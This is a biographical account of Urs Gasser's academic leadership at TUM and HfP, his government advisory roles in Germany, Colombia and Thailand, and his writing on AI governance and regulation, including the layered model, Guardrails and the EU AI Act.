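When the TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology was launched, TUM (2021) reported that the three units merged into it had 39 professorships and about 2,200 students in total. The school has one department for each former unit: Educational Sciences; Science, Technology and Society; and Governance. Two of the first three department heads had led the corresponding unit before the merger, while Gasser, the dean above them, was a newcomer.

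In *Festrede zur Gründung der TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology*, Hofmann (2021) explained the school's purpose. Over the decades TUM had added one subject after another, but problems such as climate change and energy supply cut across them. The social sciences had also remained at the edge of the university. Hofmann wanted them to take part in technical projects from the start, as equals. This would give engineers some political and ethical judgment and social scientists a solid understanding of technology.

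Hofmann backed this with new professorships. TUM had appointed nine professors in the field since 2020, was hiring ten more and planned another eight. It made most of these decisions before Gasser arrived or in his first weeks, so the growth is hard to credit to him, though he had to turn the new professors into a working faculty.

The merger does not seem to have caused a public dispute. In his founding speech, Hofmann thanked the staff for their "joint struggle" over the best solutions, which suggests some hard discussions, though such a speech would be unlikely to mention conflicts. The closest he came to describing opposition was to say that, until recently, many engineers had warned that sociologists would only keep them from their work.

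Parliament adapted the HfP law to the new structure, again without much visible conflict. Deputies from five government and opposition parties jointly introduced the Bayerischer Landtag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Hochschule für Politik München* (2021). The bill made the new school HfP's partner faculty in place of the School of Governance and replaced HfP's former English name, Bavarian School of Public Policy, with the present one.

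The law lets one person be both rector and dean if the advisory board and TUM's president agree. Da Conceição-Heldt had already combined the two offices, but both of hers were in political science. Gasser's school also trains science teachers and employs philosophers and historians, so his two offices have less in common. According to the explanatory notes to the 2021 bill, TUM's president should make sure when proposing a rector that the school's range of expertise is sufficiently covered, so that the two institutions develop together.

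Having one person in both offices makes coordination easier, but it also removes a check. Under the basic rules that Hochschule für Politik München (2015) adopted after the move to TUM, the governing bodies of HfP and those of its partner faculty cannot overrule each other, and TUM's president settles conflicts between them. A political scientist who thinks that HfP is losing out to the rest of the school cannot turn to a rector who is independent of the dean.

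### Gasser's account of the aim

In a 2022 TUM interview, *What does society need from us?*, Gasser said he made the move partly because he wanted to return to Europe and partly because he liked TUM's view of how the role of universities was changing. He treated the school's contribution as an open question, asking what social scientists can offer a technical university in a time of climate change and pandemics.

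Gasser answered that the technologies engineers develop will only be successful and beneficial if people see them "in a social, political, economic and ethical context". TUM calls this approach "human-centered engineering". The claim about benefit is easier to accept than the one about success, because plenty of technologies have sold well while doing harm. Gasser gave no example of a technology that failed because its makers ignored its context. Still, the idea is consistent with his earlier St. Gallen essay, in which the effect of information depended on the person and the setting.

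The interviewer asked whether students who had enrolled for physics or aerospace engineering wanted any of this. Gasser's impression, after a few months at TUM, was that their interest was "enormous", since the young people in the climate and social justice movements were also the ones studying there. The project weeks Hofmann had announced would be a more practical test. From the summer of 2023, students would work in interdisciplinary teams.

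Gasser described the gap between research and politics that the pandemic had exposed. Politicians have to make decisions faster than researchers work. Researchers also "love complexity" and struggle to turn it into a clear recommendation, whereas politicians have to simplify to explain their decisions to the public. He therefore thought that a university had to explain its ideas in terms that outsiders could understand, in addition to teaching well and producing excellent research.

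### The TUM Think Tank and other programs

The TUM Think Tank is the main attempt to close that gap. It brings together people from research, business, government and civil society to work on shared problems. Agora Verkehrswende's *TUM Think Tank* lists the think tank's two guiding questions: how to design technologies in a democratic, responsible and human-centered way, and how to use them for the good of society.

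According to TUM's profile, Gasser "spearheaded" the Think Tank. He may well have built it, but it was planned before he took office. In the notes to their July 2021 bill, the deputies wrote that a think tank at HfP would work with TUM's researchers on statements and recommendations about political, economic, ecological and social problems. The bill added such recommendations to HfP's legal tasks. TUM had already recruited Gasser by then, so he could have contributed to the plan, though the bill does not mention him.

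The TUM profile names four other programs that he launched:

- The TUM Generative AI Task Force deals with AI systems that produce text, images and other content. Gasser co-leads it, according to his biography at the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.
- The TUM Quantum Social Lab is concerned with quantum technology and society. Stanford Law School, where Gasser is a fellow at a center for responsible quantum technology, lists him as the lab's founder and places it inside the Think Tank.
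- The Friedrich Schiedel Fellowship for Technology in Society is a fellowship program.
- The Global Tech Policy Practice is, as its name suggests, about technology policy in different countries.

The profile is good evidence that Gasser starts programs, but it gives no start dates, budgets or results for any of them, so it is weak evidence of what they have achieved. The formats resemble those from his time at Harvard.

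In 2026, the Think Tank joined Catalyst GER, a program that starts from the question of why good ideas from the social sciences so often go unused. TUM's *New program for spin-offs from the social sciences* (2026) attributes this to a lack of money and established routes into practice. Universities know how to help an engineer found a company around an invention, but someone who has found a better way to strengthen democracy or improve public health has much less support.

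The program follows a British model, and TUM is one of eight German universities in the pilot. In the first of three phases, researchers take an online course on how to put findings into practice. Teams with a specific project can then apply for workshops, where they look for uses for their research and for people who need it. The result may be a start-up, a consulting service, a training course or a public initiative. The most promising team receives the TUM SHAPE Impact Award and intensive support in the third phase.

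TUM announced the pilot program on 19 March 2026, so there are no finished products to judge yet. It is also unclear how much Gasser contributed to the program. The announcement quotes Hofmann and does not mention Gasser, and an outside group, SHAPE Impact Kollektiv, offers the program at all eight universities. But the pilot fits what he asked for in the 2022 interview, since it gives researchers practical help in reaching people outside the university.

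### Second terms

Gasser kept both of his offices when they came up for renewal. HfP's advisory board reappointed him as rector on 17 June 2024. The law sets a term of six years but allows HfP to choose a shorter one, and the 2015 basic rules of the Hochschule für Politik München set it at six semesters, or three years. They also require an election at least three months before a term ends. The June reappointment fits these rules, so his second term most likely runs until the end of September 2027.

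Gasser was then elected dean of the TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology in July 2025. The school's *Results of the 2025 university elections* reports his win but doesn't give the number of votes or name an opponent. The month comes from the TUM School of Natural Sciences' *Results of the University Elections in July 2025* (2025). Professors, academic staff, other employees and students all vote for the dean, but the professors' votes carry just over half of the total weight. Candidates also need the approval of the university's leadership.

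The *Grundordnung der Technischen Universität München* (2023), the university's basic rules, sets a dean's term at three years, or five if the leadership and the school's council agree on this before the election. By July 2025, Gasser had been dean for almost four years, which matches neither length but would fit an initial year as founding dean followed by a normal term. His present term should end in 2028, or in 2030 if the school chose the longer term.

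In July 2026, the chair's page at TUM, also titled *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser*, still listed him as dean and rector. The page is partly out of date, because it lists as current a role in Colombia that his March 2026 profile describes as past. The election dates are better evidence, and both terms run beyond 2026 on either reading of the rules. He is also a visiting professor of law at Harvard.

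## Advice to governments and writing on AI rules

### Merkel's Digital Council

In August 2018, while he was running the Berkman Klein Center, Gasser joined the German Digital Council, a group of outside experts who advised Chancellor Angela Merkel and her ministers during her last term. The council grew out of one sentence in that year's 177-page coalition agreement. It began with ten members, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The faces behind the Digital Council* (2018), but one soon left. The council worked out of public view, and the main account of it is *German Digital Council*, a case study by Budish, Gasser and Eigen (2021).

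Merkel's office picked the members itself, after informal consultations, web searches and interviews, whereas German expert commissions usually give each interest group a seat. Many of the organizations it passed over complained. The chair was Katrin Suder, who had worked in government and business. Another member was Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, by then a professor at Oxford, who later wrote a book and two essays with Gasser.

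Under its bylaws, the council was to question government projects, alert ministers early to new technical and economic developments, and act as a symbol of digitalization. Its topics included public services, work, data, skills and start-ups. It did not deal with infrastructure, cybersecurity or research because other bodies covered them. Members met the chancellor and key ministers at least twice a year and kept their discussions confidential. They had no staff and no authority over any ministry, and they received only an allowance for work that at times took as many hours as a part-time job.

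The council decided not to publish written recommendations. Its members trained senior officials in workshops and helped with particular projects. When a minister made a commitment at a meeting, they put it on a slide and marked its progress in red, yellow or green. But the ministries reported their own progress, and one official told Budish and colleagues that the reports were not always accurate. The meetings also came right after cabinet meetings, so ministers often arrived preoccupied with that day's crisis.

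Budish and colleagues give the council a part in several changes:

- Members urged the government to make better use of data. The chancellery then drafted a national data strategy, consulting them on numerous versions, and the government adopted it in January 2021.
- They helped to set up DigitalService4Germany, a software unit outside the usual administrative structures. By March 2021 it had 30 employees and four projects.
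- They promoted a law to connect official registers, so that citizens would no longer have to submit the same papers again and again. Earlier attempts had failed because the governing parties could not agree on data protection. Members held well over 200 discussions with ministries and politicians, and both chambers of parliament then approved a bill that used the tax number as a common identifier.
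- The chancellor's office switched to digital communication on the council's advice, and other agencies slowly followed.

The strategy, the software unit and the law all exist, but it is unclear how much the council contributed to them. The evidence is strongest for the register law, because Budish and colleagues name both the obstacle and how the members got around it. Even on that law, they heard only one side, since they interviewed council members and a handful of officials who had worked closely with them. They reported the answers anonymously. The council had suggested the study, and one of the three authors was a council member.

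Budish and colleagues disclose all of this and state that their assessment is not impartial. Yet they open by saying the council had "a significant impact" on Merkel's digital policies, which such interviews cannot establish. They also report "measurable" effects, although the council's members had tried to set measurable goals and given up. Finding out whether 50 trained officials work differently afterwards is much harder than counting them. Gasser's thesis on information and causation had dealt with the same difficulty.

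The study is more convincing on what went wrong, since insiders had little reason to exaggerate that. At the end, the three argue that an outside assessment would offer other governments "scant additional guidance" because so much depended on German circumstances. This is the study's weakest claim, since a government thinking of copying the council would surely want to know whether it worked.

Gasser's own contribution also can't be identified from the anonymous interviews. A podcast of the German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2021) gives a small clue. In it, his fellow member Ijad Madisch thought the state could and should digitize faster, but said he had learned from Gasser to value a certain calm and slowness.

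### Colombia's ethics framework and expert mission

Colombia was one of the governments that copied the council. Gasser's work there had begun a year earlier with a draft ethics framework for AI that Armando Guío Español wrote for the government. Gasser led the Berkman Klein Center's Policy Practice on AI, which helped governments and other organizations put AI principles into effect. On 24 November 2020, the program held a roundtable with the Colombian government on the draft and its implications for young people (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). Gasser then gave a keynote at the framework's launch and discussed the role of government with President Iván Duque, according to the center's *Some Reflections on the Role of Government in Trustworthy AI* (2020).

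Guío Español was an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, so the roundtable was closer to feedback from colleagues than to an independent review. Guío Español (2021) presented the framework in *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* as a discussion document that did not express the government's official views. By 2022 the center was describing it as a guide for the country's policymaking. Either the framework had gained standing by then or the center was overstating its role.

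The president's expert commission, the AI Expert Mission, followed the framework and started on 21 October 2021. Its purpose was to help put Colombia's AI policy into practice, especially in education and employment. TUM notes that the German council inspired it. Gasser was one of ten experts, and Sandra Cortesi, his longtime co-author at Harvard, was the director. Over nine months the group held four plenary meetings and worked on three projects: a learning platform in English and Spanish, a policy lab on gender and the future of work, and a plan for using AI to protect the environment. The experts divided the projects among themselves, and it is unclear which ones Gasser worked on.

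Unlike the German council, the mission left written advice. In *Recomendaciones para el desarrollo y fortalecimiento de la IA en Colombia*, Gómez Ayerbe, Mujica and colleagues (2022) collected recommendations from its discussions, while noting that the text did not commit any of the experts. The recommendations included assessing the impact of algorithms before deciding whether their use is acceptable, and collecting training data in Colombian Spanish and the country's other languages. They also warned against concentrating on programmers, of whom Colombia had recently trained 100,000. These programmers might struggle to compete with peers abroad, while the country neglected the social sciences and creative professions, where it had strengths.

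The government planned to use the recommendations in its development plan for 2022–2026 and to have a committee follow them up. But the mission ended in July 2022, and Duque left office the next month. In February 2025 Colombia published a new AI policy that runs to 2030. According to Digital Watch's *Colombia's national AI policy*, the new policy builds on the 2019 one and acknowledges that serious problems remain in talent, data and governance, all areas on which the mission had given advice. *Ethical Frameworks and Regulatory Governance* (Thoene, Alonso and Benavides, 2024) describes Colombia as Latin America's leader in formulating AI strategies, but the country seems to have found it harder to carry them out.

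### Thailand and UNESCO

In Thailand, Gasser chairs the International Policy Advisory Panel on AI. The panel advises the AI Governance Center at the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), part of the digital ministry, on AI governance, publications, training and international contacts. Gasser was chair by March 2026, but the date of his appointment is unclear.

He had also helped create the center that the panel advises. TUM's *Insights from Building an AI Governance Clinic in Thailand* describes how he and Constanze Albrecht drew lessons from "incubating" the center, then called the AI Governance Clinic, with ETDA and the Digital Asia Hub Thailand. The center now works with his Generative AI Task Force in Munich.

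Some of the panel's nine members had worked with Gasser in his earlier posts. ETDA's *International Policy Advisory Panel* lists Peter Parycek, who sat on the German council, and Cortesi. People who have worked together can start quickly, but they are less likely to challenge the chair. "You can't learn a lot just talking to the same people," a German official had said to explain why new people were chosen for Merkel's council.

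The Thai center offers guidelines, testing tools and advice, according to the OECD, but its expansion has been slower. The Tech for Good Institute's *Rules in Action* reports that in June 2025 Thailand announced a regional training center, the AI Governance Practice Center, with support from ETDA and UNESCO. A year later, ETDA's press release *ETDA to Host AI Governance Week 2026* still described it as "planned". That week's program included a discussion of the fourth draft of an AI regulation. It is too early to say what the panel has changed.

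Gasser also belongs to UNESCO's high-level expert group on its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The group helps UNESCO develop tools and methods for countries to apply the recommendation. His work in Thailand is similar, where ETDA planned a June 2026 launch for a guide to assessing the ethical impact of AI. He also has advisory roles with the OECD, UNICEF and the World Economic Forum, and sits on a working group on generative AI at the US National Academies of Sciences. His individual contribution to these bodies is hard to trace.

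### The layered model of 2017

Most of these posts involved turning general principles into working rules. Gasser had set out a way to organize that task in *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017), published in a computing magazine. His co-author, Virgílio Almeida, is a Brazilian computer scientist who was then also affiliated with the Berkman Klein Center.

Gasser and Almeida thought that lists of AI's problems, such as bias, privacy and lost jobs, were not enough. Few people understand the systems, societies disagree about what they want from them, and traditional lawmaking copes badly with uncertainty. They borrowed a solution from engineering. Designers of complex systems often divide them into layers, so that they can work on one part without having to analyze every connection to the others. The internet works this way. Gasser and Almeida proposed three layers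 between society and AI applications:

- The technical layer is the foundation and consists of algorithms and data. Here belong principles for accountable algorithms (responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness) and rules for collecting and using data without discrimination.
- The ethical layer contains concerns that apply to every kind of AI. Human rights are one source of principles, and the engineering association IEEE had proposed others.
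- The social and legal layer is about creating institutions and assigning responsibility. One example is an agency with the power to define AI, certify systems and exempt some research from strict liability, which is liability without fault.

Gasser and Almeida illustrated the ethical layer with software that charges certain groups higher insurance premiums because of their age or gender. A car insurer using such software would, at the technical layer, record which data went into it, test how much age affects the price, and let an auditor repeat the test. At the ethical layer, someone has to judge whether the difference in price is fair. Gasser and Almeida said that it violates equal treatment, but they concluded this too quickly, because young drivers have more accidents and many people think a price that reflects risk is fair. At the social and legal layer, a legislature could forbid pricing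 by gender, allow pricing by age, and have a regulator check the software.

Gasser and Almeida also gave the model a time scale, which applies to the instruments and not to the layers. They suggested working on standards and principles for algorithms in the near term. In the middle and long term, countries could pass specific laws for mature AI applications. For the insurer, a common auditing standard would therefore come before a statute on pricing. Existing law, including human rights law, would apply throughout.

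Events partly followed this order. Public and private bodies wrote hundreds of sets of AI principles before the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. But the EU acted before the technology had matured, less than two years after ChatGPT came out.

The model is good for sorting questions but less helpful to the insurer's managers, because none of its layers represents the organization that uses the system. Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) cited the model in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* and proposed an "hourglass" model that fills this gap. In their model, laws and principles reach an AI system through the organization, a middle layer that has to translate them into everyday procedures. Gasser later gave this problem more attention.

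### Guardrails

In 2024 Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger published *Guardrails: Guiding Human Decisions in the Age of AI*. The College of Europe's catalog entry for the book defines guardrails, a term taken from the barriers along a highway, as the outside influences on a decision: the information at hand, social norms, laws and, increasingly, technology. When a doctor chooses a treatment, for example, the guardrails are test results, professional custom, malpractice law and perhaps diagnostic software. This meaning is much broader than the one common in the AI industry, where guardrails are usually the filters and rules that keep a chatbot from producing harmful material.

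Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's main question in *Guardrails* is what makes a guardrail good. They want guardrails to preserve human agency and take account of people's social setting, according to the publisher's description in The Living Library. They also want rules that can change as people learn. These principles can conflict, because a rule that protects society often takes a choice away from someone. The principles alone do not determine how much choice to give up.

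Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger doubt purely technical fixes because handing a decision to software may not remove the faults of human judgment. They cite an algorithm that rejected mortgage applications because the applicants were Black. A bank might adopt such a system to make lending more objective and end up automating the discrimination. The two therefore want designers to be able to explain how their systems reach a result, and people to oversee those systems.

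Kirkus Reviews (2023) found interesting ideas in the book but called it "a dense, complex read" for an academic audience. Its reviewer also warned that anyone hoping for a single model of regulation would be disappointed. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who reviewed the book for *Science*, enjoyed it very much. But Bryson (2024) wrote on her blog that she had expected at least part of it to deal with the guardrails on generative AI, which were then in fashion. The book defines guardrails broadly, and if the term covers nearly everything that influences a decision, it does little to show which influence to change.

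### From the AI Act to constant revision

On 15 June 2023, the day after the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, *Science* published Gasser's editorial "An EU landmark for AI governance". The act's requirements for AI products on the European market become stricter as the risk rises, and are particularly strict for systems in areas such as education, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

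A year later, Gasser put the act in a wider context in *Governing AI With Intelligence*, an article in the policy journal Issues in Science and Technology. He distinguished three functions of AI rules. Some restrict the use of AI, such as city bans on facial recognition. Some enable its development or use, such as subsidies or "sandboxes", in which companies may test products without following every regulation. Others reduce imbalances between companies and the public, for example by requiring disclosure or teaching people about AI. He thought countries mostly want similar things from these rules but combine them differently because their economies, institutions and values differ. He therefore warned against copying the EU's act wholesale.

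Gasser recommended "tentative governance", meaning rules that leave room for experiments and are easy to update or repeal. He also applied interoperability, a longtime theme of his work, to law. Countries could keep different AI laws but align parts of them, such as the methods for assessing risk, so that those parts work together across borders. He wanted more money for the skills that hospitals, banks and public offices need to follow the rules.

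Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger took the case for variety further in an essay for *Foreign Policy* that September. The Berkman Klein Center's *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation* (2024) summarizes the essay as a defense of experimentation, provided regulators can learn from one another. They conceded that different rules in different places raise costs, but rejected the warning that this harms consumers, calling it partly self-serving and "analytically flawed". According to *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a round-up of proposals, they argued that it made sense to try several approaches because nobody had yet clearly defined the goals of AI regulation. They also thought the world lacked institutions suited to comparing the results.

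In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) found that the AI Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentation than the "Brussels effect" many observers expected, in which EU rules become the global standard because companies and governments elsewhere adopt them. This gives some independent support to Gasser's prediction that countries would not simply copy the act, but not to his view that variety leads to better rules.

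He has also written about quantum technology, which uses the physics of very small particles for computing, communication and measurement. In 2023 he co-wrote an article proposing a framework for developing it responsibly. In April 2024 he, Eline de Jong and Mauritz Kop followed it with "A call for responsible quantum technology" in *Nature Physics*. In September 2025 he and Palfrey published *Advanced Introduction to Law and Digital Technologies*, a textbook on the wider field both had worked in for two decades.

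Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger published *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, his most developed statement on regulatory learning, in The Regulatory Review in February 2026. The European Commission had announced in the fall of 2025 that it would revise the AI Act, reportedly under American pressure, and civil society groups objected. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger were uneasy about how certain both sides were. They wrote that in the early days of steam trains, authorities feared passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. Lawmakers, they argued, could now be worrying about the wrong risks of AI.

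They argued against waiting to regulate, which they compared to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. In their view, governments don't have to choose between bad rules now and no rules until later, because they can change rules. They said regulators should collect evidence from a rule's first draft to its last revision and improve how they learn.

It is hard to tell whether regulators who revise a rule are learning or giving in to pressure. The Commission announced its revision before the act was fully in force, when there was little evidence of how it worked. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger set the politics aside and did not say whether the change was justified. But rules that are easy to revise are also easier for companies to lobby against, and the groups that had fought for the act had reason to worry about that. Learning by revision also works best when mistakes are reversible.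 Gasser had mentioned in 2024 that some people see AI's risks as existential, and experiments are a poor way to learn about risks of that kind.
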